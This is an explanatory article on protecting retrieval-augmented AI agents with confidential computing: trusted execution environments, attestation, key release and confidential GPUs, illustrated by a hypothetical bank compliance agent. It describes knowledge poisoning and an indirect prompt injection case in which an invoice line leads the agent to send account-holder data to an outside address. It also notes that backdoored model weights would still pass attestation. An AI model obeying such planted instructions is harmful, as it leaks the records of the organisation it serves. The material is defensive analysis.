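# Securing Confidential Computing and Retrieval-Augmented Generation in AI Agents

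## What a retrieval-augmented agent is and what protected hardware does for it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches relevant passages from a collection of documents, the knowledge base, and gives them to a language model along with the question to be answered. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing searches and tool calls to carry out a task. Companies combine the two so that a model can work with records that were not in its training data, such as contracts, patient files or payments. The agent often runs on someone else's server. Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that keep a server's owner from reading or changing what a customer runs on it. It does not check whether a fetched document is true or stop an agent from sending data away.

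A hypothetical bank's compliance department uses an agent to look for conflicts of interest among staff. The agent runs on a server that the bank rents from a cloud provider. It searches staff and transaction records, uses a language model to decide what to do next, and can send messages inside and outside the bank. It holds a password for the records and a key for the messaging system. The bank worries that someone at the cloud provider will copy the records, and protected hardware helps a great deal to prevent this. The bank also worries that the agent itself will send the records to the wrong person, but protected hardware does very little to prevent that.

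### From documents to an answer

The system prepares the knowledge base before anyone asks a question. It splits each document into passages, typically a few paragraphs long. An encoder, a smaller language model, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the meaning of the text. Texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The system stores the embeddings in a vector index, a data structure for finding the ones nearest to a query.

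When a question arrives, the encoder embeds it too. The index returns the *k* passages whose embeddings score highest against the question's embedding, and the system copies those passages into the model's prompt. The model writes its answer from that prompt.

The paper that gave the method its name, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), scores passages by inner product. For a question *x* and a passage *z*, one encoder produces the vector **q**(*x*), another produces **d**(*z*), and the probability of choosing the passage is

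$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

The inner product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The exponential turns the scores into positive numbers without changing their order, so a system that retrieves only the top *k* passages can rank by inner product alone. Comparing the question with every passage is slow for a large collection. Approximate search methods avoid most of the comparisons but sometimes miss a good passage.

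Suppose the bank's agent searches for payments to a company called Tarn Freight, and the query vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Passage | Embedding | Inner product with the query | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "£72,000 paid to Tarn Freight, approved by employee 114" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 | 46% |
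| "Tarn Freight joined the supplier list in March" | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 + 0 + 0 = 0.64 | 33% |
| "The Leeds office closes on 2 May" | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0 + 0.17 + 0 = 0.17 | 21% |

With *k* = 2, the payment and the supplier entry go into the prompt and the office notice stays out. Truth plays no part in the calculation. A forged payment record with the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) would score 1.00, take first place and push the supplier entry out of the prompt. (Planting text for this purpose is called knowledge poisoning.)

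In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the path from source to response into six stages: the external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, assembly of the prompt, generation, and the response with any later repair. They stress that an attacker who can influence the sources or the search can steer the answer without altering the model or the user's question. Of the 64 attack papers they classified, 42 describe attacks that begin by putting malicious content into the collection.

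### What an agent adds

The pipeline above searches only once, so it fails when one search depends on the result of another. For example, checking whether employee 114 has a stake in Tarn Freight requires a search for that employee number. The number appears only in a passage found by the search for payments, so the compliance officer could not have included it in the original question.

An agent gets around this by looping. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such systems, write the loop down formally. At step *t* the agent has a working memory *M<sub>t</sub>*, which at the start contains only the user's question. The model chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, which can be a search, a reasoning step, a call to some other tool, or a stop. The result *o<sub>t</sub>* goes into the memory:

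$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid M_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{o_t\}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given the memory so far. The loop runs until the model ends it or it reaches a fixed step limit, and the model then writes its answer from everything in memory. Mishra and colleagues count a system as agentic RAG only if it loops this way, writes its search queries from the current memory, calls the retriever as a tool, and keeps its memory from step to step.

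In the bank's case, the agent finds the payment, reads the number 114, and searches the staff records for that employee's outside interests. It finds a declared 30 percent holding in Tarn Freight. It then looks up the bank's rule on approving payments to connected companies and drafts a message to the compliance officer. It can also judge a result to be poor and search again with different words, or switch to another search method. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists both abilities among the standard components of such systems.

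Many agents also have long-term memory. They store records of past tasks as embeddings and search them later, which amounts to RAG over the agent's own history. A false entry in this store can therefore resurface weeks later in an unrelated task. Agents have tools too, along with the passwords and keys needed to use them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, describes tool calls as the main way agents affect the world and as some of the most privileged operations they perform.

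In this loop, every retrieved passage enters the agent's memory, and the agent's next action depends on that memory. A bad passage can therefore spoil the answer, as it can in a system that searches only once, but it can also change which record the agent opens next or whom it writes to.

### Data in use

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest in storage, data in transit across a network, and data in use by a processor (Confidential Computing Consortium, *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, 2022). Encryption has long protected the first two, so the bank can keep its records encrypted on disk and send them over an encrypted connection. But an ordinary processor needs the unencrypted numbers to compute the inner products in the table, and the model needs the unencrypted words to answer a question.

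On a normal rented server, those numbers and words sit unencrypted in memory. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine on top of a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server among several virtual machines. The host operator is whoever controls the physical server and the software beneath the virtual machine, including the hypervisor. According to Intel's documentation, the hypervisor and the host's operating system have full access to the virtual machine's memory in this traditional arrangement.

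Bursell (2026), in *Protecting Agentic AI Workloads with Confidential Computing*, explains why this is worse for agents than for most programs. An agent needs an identity, so that others know whom they are dealing with, and usually a secret key to authorise actions. Anyone who controls the machine can alter the identity, or steal the key and use it to do everything the owner delegated to the agent. Companies that own their machines face this risk too. Bursell, who directs the Consortium, points out that a system administrator in a company's own data centre does not normally have the authority of the chief financial officer, but could tamper with that officer's agent.

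A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts running code and data, so that the machine's operator cannot read or change them. The Consortium defines it by three properties, each of which a TEE has to provide with "a level of assurance":

- **Data confidentiality:** unauthorised parties cannot view data while it is in use inside the TEE.
- **Data integrity:** they cannot add, remove or alter that data.
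- **Code integrity:** they cannot add, remove or alter the code that runs there.

The Consortium defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use by computing inside a hardware-based TEE that supports attestation. Attestation is a signed hardware report that lets a remote party check what the TEE runs. The Consortium requires hardware because an attacker who breaks into one layer of a system can bypass protection in the layer above it.

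In the most common design, the processor holds an encryption key that the hypervisor cannot read. The processor encrypts data on the way out to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back in. If the hypervisor tries to read that memory, it gets ciphertext or an error. Code inside the TEE works on unencrypted data, which makes the method fast enough for language models. The main alternatives are homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, and secure multi-party computation, which splits the data among several machines. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of these methods at two to four orders of magnitude. At that rate, an answer that normally takes one second would take about two minutes to three hours. Homomorphic encryption also does not prevent tampering with the code, according to the Consortium's comparison, though it requires no trust in a chip maker's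 isolation.

The definition's boundaries are unclear. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025) reports criticism that the Consortium never settled whether "hardware-based" includes firmware. Most people in the field treat Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as a TEE, but Amazon attributes their isolation to its own hypervisor and memory controllers. Michaud and colleagues could not establish how much the isolation depends on the dedicated hardware, which matters to customers who want protection from Amazon itself.

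### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) differ mostly in how much software they enclose. Enclosing more software saves the developer work but enlarges the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

**Process enclaves** protect part of a single program. Intel introduced the best-known design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), in 2015. The developer chooses which code and data go into the enclave, and even the operating system does not need to be trusted. The developer must split the program correctly, because a secret left in ordinary memory has no protection. In the original version, all enclaves on a machine shared only about 128 megabytes of memory, far too little for a large language model. Later server chips relaxed the limits, and Intel dropped SGX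 from its newer personal computer chips. Forough and colleagues consider SGX suited to small, valuable pieces of an agent, such as its credentials.

**Confidential virtual machines** protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software runs without changes. AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in 2016, which gives each virtual machine its own memory encryption key. Encryption alone was not enough, because a malicious hypervisor that cannot read a page of memory can still replace it with an old encrypted copy or move pages around. The 2020 extension, SEV-SNP, added integrity protection against both attacks. Intel's counterpart, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), arrived on server processors in 2023. The drawback of protecting the whole virtual machine is that a flaw anywhere in its operating system can expose the data.

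Arm's version, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), provides protected virtual machines called realms. Arm had offered a TEE called TrustZone since 2004, and many phones use it, but Linaro explains that it provides a single secure area, typically controlled by the platform's vendor. That design doesn't accommodate many customers who distrust both each other and the host. According to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), no production cloud offered CCA as of early 2026, while the three largest providers all offered SEV-SNP.

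**Confidential GPUs** extend the protection to the graphics processors that run large models. A confidential virtual machine alone would leave the model's weights and the user's text exposed in the GPU's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the virtual machine and the GPU exchange data. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key. Because the GPU is not allowed to read the virtual machine's private memory, the driver places encrypted data in a shared area, and the GPU copies it into its own protected memory and decrypts it. This requires a processor with TDX or SEV. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt traffic between GPUs, but the older Hopper chips do not in their eight-GPU mode.

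The speed penalty is now small. In the tests published in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, switching the protection on cost a model with 397 billion parameters between 1 and 7.5 percent of its throughput, depending on the load. (These are the vendor's own measurements, of a model answering prompts, without any searching or tool use.)

The bank would probably choose a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU. This would put the agent's software, its working memory, its keys and the model inside the protected boundary, but not the messaging service or any outside database.

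### Four adversaries

Whether this arrangement is secure depends on whom the bank is worried about. Forough and colleagues distinguish four adversaries.

| Adversary | Position in the bank's case | What a TEE does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can plant content | A supplier who writes the text on an invoice that the agent will later read | Does not stop the text from influencing the agent |
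| Neighbour on the same server | Another customer of the cloud provider, with a virtual machine on the same hardware | Blocks direct reading of memory; leaves some indirect leaks |
| Host operator | An administrator at the cloud provider, or an intruder with that administrator's access | Blocks reading and altering of protected memory: this is the adversary TEEs are built to stop |
| Compromised fellow agent | A credit-checking agent at another firm that sends results to the bank's agent | Can prove which software the other agent runs, but not that its messages are honest |

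The survey presents the attackers in order of increasing strength. The first is an outsider with no special access to the machine, yet the hardware protects least against this attacker.

Protected hardware does protect the agent from the host operator, but with limits that its designers state openly. An operator can always switch the server off, and designers of current TEEs don't claim to prevent this. An operator may also be able to restart a virtual machine from an old snapshot, unless the system has a separate way to detect it. The bank's agent could then lose last week's finding about employee 114 from its memory. The operator can also still see a good deal from outside, such as when the agent calls a tool and how often it searches.

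Sources disagree about physical attacks, which makes the phrase "protected from the host operator" hard to compare between products. The Consortium says confidential computing should address simple physical attacks, such as listening in on the wires between processor and memory, and excludes only those that need long or invasive access to the chip. Michaud and colleagues leave all hardware attacks out of their attacker model. The Consortium says it aims only to make attacks by the operator not "economically or logically viable", and concedes that this may not hold for a nation state.

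The neighbour has less power than the operator but can still exploit shared parts of the machine. Forough and colleagues cite the LeftoverLocals vulnerability, in which data left in shared GPU memory let one customer reconstruct another's conversation with a model. A TEE makes such direct reading harder but does much less to prevent inferences from timing or from competition for the processor's cache. Intel's threat model for SGX explicitly excludes these side channels.

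The fellow agent poses a different problem because the bank has chosen to receive its messages. If both agents run in TEEs, each can check the other's software before accepting anything from it. But an agent whose software passes the check may still have read something misleading, and its reports would then mislead the bank's agent.

### Why authentic software can act on malicious text

Suppose a supplier adds a line to an invoice telling any automated reader to send the list of account holders to an outside address. A bank's agent retrieves the invoice while checking payments, and the text enters its working memory. The model treats the line as an instruction and calls the messaging tool. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads.

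The hardware worked correctly throughout. Nobody read the protected memory from outside or altered the program. The measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the TEE, was the same after the attack as before because it doesn't cover documents the software reads later. The message left the server through the proper tool with a valid key.

In a conventional program, the code determines what happens and the data is only what the code operates on. Forough and colleagues argue that agents break this separation, because the model decides which tools to call based on the text it reads. A conventional service also checks a credential before each operation, whereas an agent already holds the credentials, and the limits on their use are often written only in ordinary language. When a bank's agent processes a supplier's invoice, those limits sit in the same memory as the invoice,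 and the model has no reliable way to tell the bank's instructions from the supplier's text.

If someone tampered with the model's weights during training, the altered model would still load into the TEE, produce the expected measurement and run with those changes in place.

Bursell calls confidential computing "a perfect fit" for agents, and writes that those who deal with a protected agent can be sure that nobody has compromised it or taken its data. This is roughly right for people and programs with access to the machine, subject to the limits above, but it goes too far as a general claim because the supplier in the example never needed that access. The bank could reduce the risk by restricting which addresses the agent may write to, or by requiring a person to approve outgoing messages. A TEE can protect the program that enforces such a rule from the host operator, but the bank still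 has to write the rule.

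## How a protected machine proves what it runs and receives its keys

The bank encrypts its staff records, so the agent needs the key to read them. If the bank stored the key on the rented server's disk, the host operator could copy it. Sending the key over the network is also risky, because the operator could set up an ordinary virtual machine to receive it, and from outside that machine can look just like a confidential one. With attestation, the processor signs a report on the software it has loaded, and the bank releases the key only if the report passes several checks.

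### From start-up to the first key

The report relies on hashes, which are short, fixed-length strings that a hash function computes from files of any size. Changing one character of a file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

When a confidential virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes the firmware, which runs first. The firmware hashes the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can do the same for the programs that follow. Each component $c_i$ goes into a running value:

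$$m_i = H\left(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i)\right)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. The last value is the measurement, though some chips keep several such values for different stages of the start-up. A malicious program that loads late in the sequence cannot delete its own entry. It can only add to the running value, and it would have to find an addition that produces the measurement of honest software.

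The virtual machine then contacts the verifier, a program the bank runs on a computer it trusts. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The virtual machine creates a public and a private key for the connection and requests a report from the hardware. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP leave 64 bytes of the report for software to fill, and the virtual machine puts a hash of the nonce and its public key there. The hardware adds the measurement, the firmware version and the security settings.

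On AMD's chips, a separate security processor signs the report. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer process on Intel's. The virtual machine gets a report from Intel's TDX module and passes it to the Quoting Enclave, which runs on the same host but outside the virtual machine. The Quoting Enclave signs the report with a key that traces back to Intel, and the virtual machine sends the signed report, called a "quote", to the verifier.

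The verifier has to check all of this, and it's easy to leave something out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI features on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. The auditors found 28 issues before launch, eight of them severe, and several came from missing or faulty checks.

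To check the report's signature, the verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to the chip maker's published root key and confirms that the maker has not revoked any of them. Without this check, the operator could write a report on a laptop with any measurement in it. An attacker who extracts the signing key from a real chip can still forge reports that pass.

WhatsApp's reports originally contained no timestamp and no random value from the user's phone, so a phone could not tell whether a report was fresh. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and presented the old report to every phone that connected. Meta now includes in the report a random number that the phone sends at the start of each connection. Trail of Bits recommends deriving this value from the full record of the opening exchange.

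The report must also contain the virtual machine's public key. Otherwise the operator could fetch a fresh, valid report from a real confidential virtual machine and attach it to a connection that ends somewhere else.

Old firmware can have known vulnerabilities, and researchers have published attacks that extract keys from older SEV-SNP versions. WhatsApp's software checked the firmware version, but it read the number from the attestation report, which the firmware fills in. Compromised firmware could therefore falsely report a current version. Meta fixed this by reading the version from AMD's signed certificate for the chip, which the firmware cannot forge.

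If the verifier does not compare the measurement with an expected value, the operator can load a program that copies every record to a file, and the report will still pass the checks for a real chip, a valid signature and a fresh nonce. The verifier must also reject reports that show debug mode is on, because that mode lets the host read the protected memory.

Even a correct comparison covers only what the hardware and firmware hashed. WhatsApp's system loaded a configuration file after the measurement, and a malicious Meta employee could have used one line in it to make the system load extra code at start-up. The measurement also omitted the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system, so a malicious hypervisor could have used them to present a fake device with access to protected memory. In both cases the report would still have passed every check. Meta now restricts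 what the configuration file may contain and includes the hardware tables in the measurement.

If all the checks pass, a key broker sends the decryption key. The broker is a service that holds secrets and releases them according to rules set by their owner. It encrypts the decryption key with the public key in the report, so only the virtual machine that requested the report can read the decryption key.

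An attestation report proves which measured software started on which kind of chip. Whether that amounts to security depends on what the measurement left out, so the WhatsApp findings support a narrower claim than Martinez makes in *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here’s where to start*, which says attestation "doesn’t just claim security, it proves it". Trail of Bits considers the problems it found implementation mistakes, not flaws in TEEs as such, but expects other deployments to repeat them. Its main advice is to test with bad inputs. For the bank, that would mean sending its own verifier an old nonce, an outdated firmware version and an unknown hash, and confirming that it refuses all three.

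### Adding the GPU

The processor's report does not cover the graphics card. Without a further check, the driver could copy the model's weights and the bank's records to a card with its protection switched off, where the host could read them.

The software inside the confidential virtual machine therefore challenges the GPU with a nonce of its own. Schambach and colleagues describe the procedure for NVIDIA's Hopper cards. At startup, the GPU derives a signing key from measurements of its own hardware, and a second key built into the device certifies it. The GPU signs a report containing the nonce. The verifier follows the certificates up to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's list of correct measurements for that version of the driver and the card's firmware, compares every entry, and rejects the card if any differ.

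The report also has to come from the GPU that the virtual machine is using. Otherwise, a dishonest host could answer the challenge with a real GPU in another server while connecting the virtual machine to a device of its own. The secret key that the driver and the GPU agree on to encrypt their traffic links the report to the connection. If the GPU that signed the report is also the one at the other end of that encrypted connection, the host in between sees only ciphertext.

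The bank's broker can let the virtual machine check the GPU, relying on the measurement to show that the checking code is the right code, or it can require both reports and check them itself. Schambach and colleagues' ENCLAVEX system takes the second approach, sending both reports to a central service that holds the owner's rules and secrets. That service also runs in a TEE, so the owner can attest it before trusting it. If the cloud provider runs the verifier and the broker, the bank has to attest them to avoid trusting the provider again.

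### Which program gets which key

Many companies run software with Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages packaged programs (containers) across many servers. Confidential Containers is an open-source project that puts each small group of containers into its own confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the virtual machine downloads and unpacks the software inside protected memory. The model stays encrypted until a key broker has checked the attestation evidence. The design does not cover network connections between applications or flaws in the applications themselves.

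Schambach and colleagues note that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a running container, and that a confidential virtual machine does not prevent this by itself. Memory encryption does not help, because the administrator would be a privileged user inside the virtual machine. Their design therefore gives keys to individual programs. After the virtual machine and GPU pass attestation, a module in the operating system hashes the running application and signs the result, and the central service releases secrets only to an application on the owner's list. The module also disables the functions that would let an administrator dump the application's memory. In their tests, this extra layer did not measurably slow a language model compared with the same confidential virtual machine and GPU without it. Confidential Containers can also block command-line access by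 policy, but this works only if the measurement covers the policy.

Giving each program its own keys would suit the bank well if it divided the agent's work among a model server, a retrieval program and a tool gateway. The gateway is a small program that holds the passwords and checks every outgoing call against the bank's rules.

| Secret | Goes to | The broker should require |
|---|---|---|
| Key to the model's weights | Model server | Approved virtual machine and model server; GPU in confidential mode with approved firmware |
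| Key to the vector index and its passages | Retrieval program | Approved virtual machine and retrieval program; the GPU as well if the search runs there |
| Password for the records, key for the messaging system | Tool gateway | Approved virtual machine and gateway, including the list of addresses it may write to |

If the model belongs to another company, that company would run its own broker and set its own conditions. The last row is probably the most useful to the bank. If someone adds an outside address to the gateway's list, the hash changes and the broker withholds the messaging key until the bank approves the new list. The model server never receives that key, so text in a supplier's invoice cannot make the model reveal it. The model can still submit a message to the gateway, which will send it if the rules allow.

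Forough and colleagues likewise place the checks on searches and tool calls inside the attested boundary, next to the model and the credentials. (Agents that delegate to other agents would need a chain of attestations.)

The ongoing work is mostly administrative. Every security update changes a hash, so someone at the bank has to approve the new value before the agent can restart. Someone also has to remove the old value from the approved list. Otherwise the operator can start an old version, with bugs that have since been fixed, and still receive the keys.

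### What a matching hash is worth

A hash can show that two programs are identical, but not what they do. If the bank compiled the gateway from code that its own engineers reviewed, it can use a match to confirm that the reviewed code is running. If a vendor supplied both the program and the expected hash, a match shows only that the vendor's program is running, and that program could still copy records elsewhere.

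Publishing the source code helps only if people can connect it to the hash. Normally they can't, because compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files. The compiler may insert the date or a folder name, or process files in a different order. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the published code gets the same bytes and therefore the same hash. An outsider can then read the code, build it and compare the hashes. This is hard for a whole virtual machine, which contains an operating system and thousands of files. Trail of Bits reports that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility remained a challenge.

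A company could also publish safe software for everyone but run a special version for one person it wants to watch. To prevent this, the company records the hash of each release in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, and the user's device refuses to connect to a server if its software's hash is not in the log. The company can still release bad software, but the log will keep a permanent public record of it.

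These logs usually store their entries in a tree of hashes, which makes the check quick. Each pair of entries has a joint hash, each pair of joint hashes has another, and so on up to a single value at the top. To prove that an entry is in a log of $n$ releases, the log's operator needs to supply only about $\log_2 n$ hashes, or 20 for a log of a million entries. The device also needs evidence that everyone sees the same top value, because the operator could otherwise show a separate log to a person it is targeting. Independent parties can help by recording the top value they see and comparing their records.

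Neither method replaces the other. Outsiders can use a log to count the releases, but they need readable code to learn what each one does. Even if the code is reproducible, a device that accepts any hash the company has signed could connect to a secret version if there is no log.

### What outsiders can check in services people use

The bank can choose its software and write its own list of hashes, but someone who uses an AI feature on a phone depends on the company that made the feature. Three large companies differ in how much they have let their users check.

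Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too large for its phones. It promised to publish the software image of every release and record each one in a public log. Its devices will send data only to servers whose measurements appear in that log. Researchers can run the published images on a Mac, but Apple has released source code for only some components, so they have to inspect much of the system as compiled programs. Apple also makes the chips, the server software and the phone that does the checking.

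Meta runs the servers for Private Processing, but AMD makes the processors and NVIDIA makes the GPUs. When Meta first described the system, it promised to give outside auditors access and to reward people who find flaws, according to Engadget's *Meta has a plan to bring AI to WhatsApp chats*. The published audit fulfils part of that promise. Of the 28 issues, Meta fully fixed 16 before launch, partly fixed four, and deliberately left eight minor ones, giving its reasons. It also began using external logs to publish which machines it authorises for the service. The phone checks a proof that contains the server's key and a fingerprint of its software, as Code Like Girl's *How WhatsApp Built Cloud AI Without Breaking Its Biggest Promise?* explains, but Meta wrote the app that does the checking. Feisty Duck's *messaging encryption has come a long way but falls short* concludes that outsiders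 cannot reliably verify Meta's privacy claim.

In May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat, a private chat with its AI model, on the same kind of protected servers. Tech Times' *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption* (2026) describes two measures outside the TEE. A relay run by another company, Fastly, removes the user's internet address, and an anonymous credential shows that the user has a WhatsApp account without showing which one. These measures make it harder to direct a chosen user to a compromised server. Web searches leave the TEE and go to outside search companies, although Meta allows at most five per prompt, each up to 100 characters. An agent with access to more tools would leak more data this way.

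Google announced Private AI Compute, which is built around its own AI chips, in November 2025. It published a technical description and commissioned a review from the security firm NCC Group. The reviewers judged that Google had limited the risk of exposure well, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose the data. Apple's log and published images are meant to address the same risk at Apple, so its users probably have the most to inspect. None of the three lets an outsider rebuild the whole service from source and compare it with what is running.

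### Whether this is good enough for private messages

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, doubts that TEEs make AI compatible with secure messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, published on 18 September, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) use end-to-end encryption as their standard, because it helps give a mathematical guarantee that the company running a messaging service cannot read the messages. They are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the phone than about features that need a company's server, where the company offers a TEE as the solution.

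In 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had raised a more specific objection in its article *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which argues that confidential cloud computing has shaky foundations, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. Meta owns the servers and can send someone to open them. Defenders of the technology sometimes answer that chip makers never promised to protect against physical access, a point that *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* makes about recent hardware attacks. This is a fair defence of the chips, but it does not help WhatsApp much, because the company its users want protection from has physical access. Meta's controls on which processors the service may trust reduce this risk, but users have to rely on Meta to apply them.

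The best reply to the critics is that a TEE with attestation is much more private than the ordinary servers most people would otherwise use. When someone asks an AI model on an ordinary server about a symptom or a debt, the company can read the question and may keep it. An employee who wants to read conversations there might need only a database password, but with a TEE they have to defeat the hardware or get past the checks. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* adds that some people will not ask at all if they don't feel safe, and so lose useful information. Running the model on the phone would be more private still, but phones cannot run the largest models.

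This reply is convincing for conversations with an AI model but much weaker for messages between people. Without the AI feature, those messages would have stayed on the participants' phones, so sending them to a TEE adds a risk. Meta has announced a feature that would do this, called Side Chat. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), it will give private help inside an existing WhatsApp conversation, using what the participants are discussing. The critics' case is strongest here because one participant can bring in the AI, which then uses the others' messages as context.

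The bank is in a better position than a WhatsApp user because the bank, rather than the cloud provider, writes the agent's software and runs the verifier. The bank still has to trust the chip maker, and the cloud provider has physical access to the server.

### Signatures and quantum computers

All of this depends on digital signatures. The signer uses a private key to create a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs all sign their reports with ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves. Intel uses a 256-bit curve, and AMD and NVIDIA use 384-bit curves. AMD's root certificates use RSA instead. Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could work out an ECDSA or RSA private key from the public one and then forge reports for any software.

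The US standards institute NIST finalised its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. One of them, ML-DSA, is the most likely general replacement for ECDSA. Its signatures are much larger, at about 3,300 bytes for the middle security level against 96 for ECDSA on a 384-bit curve. Attestation happens at most once per connection, so the extra size matters little. The switch is difficult because chip makers have to change the signing code, the way the chip derives its keys and every certificate up to the root. They have to change all of these because a forger could exploit a single old signature left in the chain.

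Chip designers have begun work on this. The second version of Caliptra, an open design for the security block inside data-centre chips, supports ML-DSA. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA back the project. Servers already in use will not gain this block through a software update, so the speed of the change will depend partly on how quickly cloud providers replace their hardware.

Protecting the connection that carries the released key is more urgent. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, a threat that Tom's Guide's *Are your iPhone messages and bank accounts still safe?* describes as "harvest now, decrypt later". If the bank's broker sends the index key over a connection that a future computer can break, the attacker could eventually recover the key and use it to read any copy of the index made in the meantime. A forged report, by contrast, is useful only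 while verifiers still accept the old signature scheme. The bank can protect the connection now by updating its software to use a post-quantum method of agreeing on keys, but replacing the signatures has to wait for new chips.

Advances in AI have given companies another reason to update their encryption early. In early December 2026, eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed US government guidance to adopt newer encryption standards, after the National Security Agency warned that recent discoveries by AI companies could undermine some current security technology. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic had announced advances in cryptography research by its model Claude earlier that week, which the company said posed no imminent threat to today's computer systems.

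## Running the model and the retrieval pipeline inside protected hardware

Once the bank's agent has its keys, a compliance officer can ask it whether anyone who approves payments to Tarn Freight also owns part of the company. The question goes from the network card to the processor, then to the index and the GPU, and the answer comes back by a similar route. The host operator should see only ciphertext along the way, but this depends partly on how the bank sets up its disks, databases and connections.

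### The path of one request

The officer's computer encrypts the question with TLS, the standard protocol for secure web connections. The server's network card has no access to the confidential virtual machine's private memory, so it puts the encrypted bytes in shared memory that the host operator can read. The virtual machine copies them into private memory and decrypts them there. TLS protects the question only if the connection ends inside the virtual machine. Many cloud systems end it earlier, at a load balancer that spreads requests over several servers, and whoever runs the load balancer could then read the question.

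Software inside the virtual machine now works with plaintext. The encoder that turns the question into an embedding is usually small enough to run on the processor, so the question and its embedding can both stay in private memory. If the bank bought its embeddings from an outside company instead, that company would receive the text of every question and every document.

Next, the retrieval program searches the index. A small index fits in private memory, but a large one may have to sit on a disk that belongs to the host. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) notes that Intel TDX does not encrypt files automatically, so the customer has to set up disk encryption. Encrypted passages become plaintext only after the virtual machine reads them into memory, but the operator can still see which parts of the disk each search reads.

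A remote database is riskier. TLS protects the query in transit, but the database server has to decrypt it to search. On an ordinary server, the operator can then read both the query and the passages. The bank could avoid this by running the database in a second confidential virtual machine and attesting it before sending any queries.

The agent adds the best passages to the prompt, and the model server sends the encrypted prompt to the GPU through a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. The GPU checks that nobody has altered the prompt before decrypting it. Both sides also count their messages, so the GPU will reject an old message if the host sends it again.

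Inside the GPU, the prompt, the model's weights and the unfinished answer are all in plaintext. A hardware firewall blocks the host's access, and the memory is hard to tap because it sits in the same package as the chip. Chrapek and colleagues wrote that the newer Blackwell chips encrypt this memory, but *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) says it stays unencrypted.

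Some information leaks on the way to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examined the shared memory of a server with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The driver encrypted the contents of its control commands but left most of their metadata readable. A malicious host could use the metadata to follow the status of commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. Gu and colleagues could not determine whether the route programs use for ordinary GPU work has similar problems, because NVIDIA does not publish that part of its software.

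The GPU processes the whole prompt at once and then generates the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It encrypts each token and returns it through the staging area, and the model server turns the tokens back into text in private memory. The agent's first output is probably a request to search for payments to Tarn Freight rather than an answer, and much of the process then repeats. When the agent finishes, the virtual machine encrypts the answer and sends it to the officer.

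Tool calls permanently take data out of the protected machine. For example, a messaging service has to decrypt the agent's call to send its message. In Forough and colleagues' diagram of a single agent, retrieval databases, external storage and tools are all outside the protected boundary or only partly inside it.

### Where the slowdown comes from

Protection hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA B300, a Blackwell GPU, multiplied large matrices at 99.8 percent of normal speed with protection on. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data and commands between the CPU and the GPU, or between GPUs.

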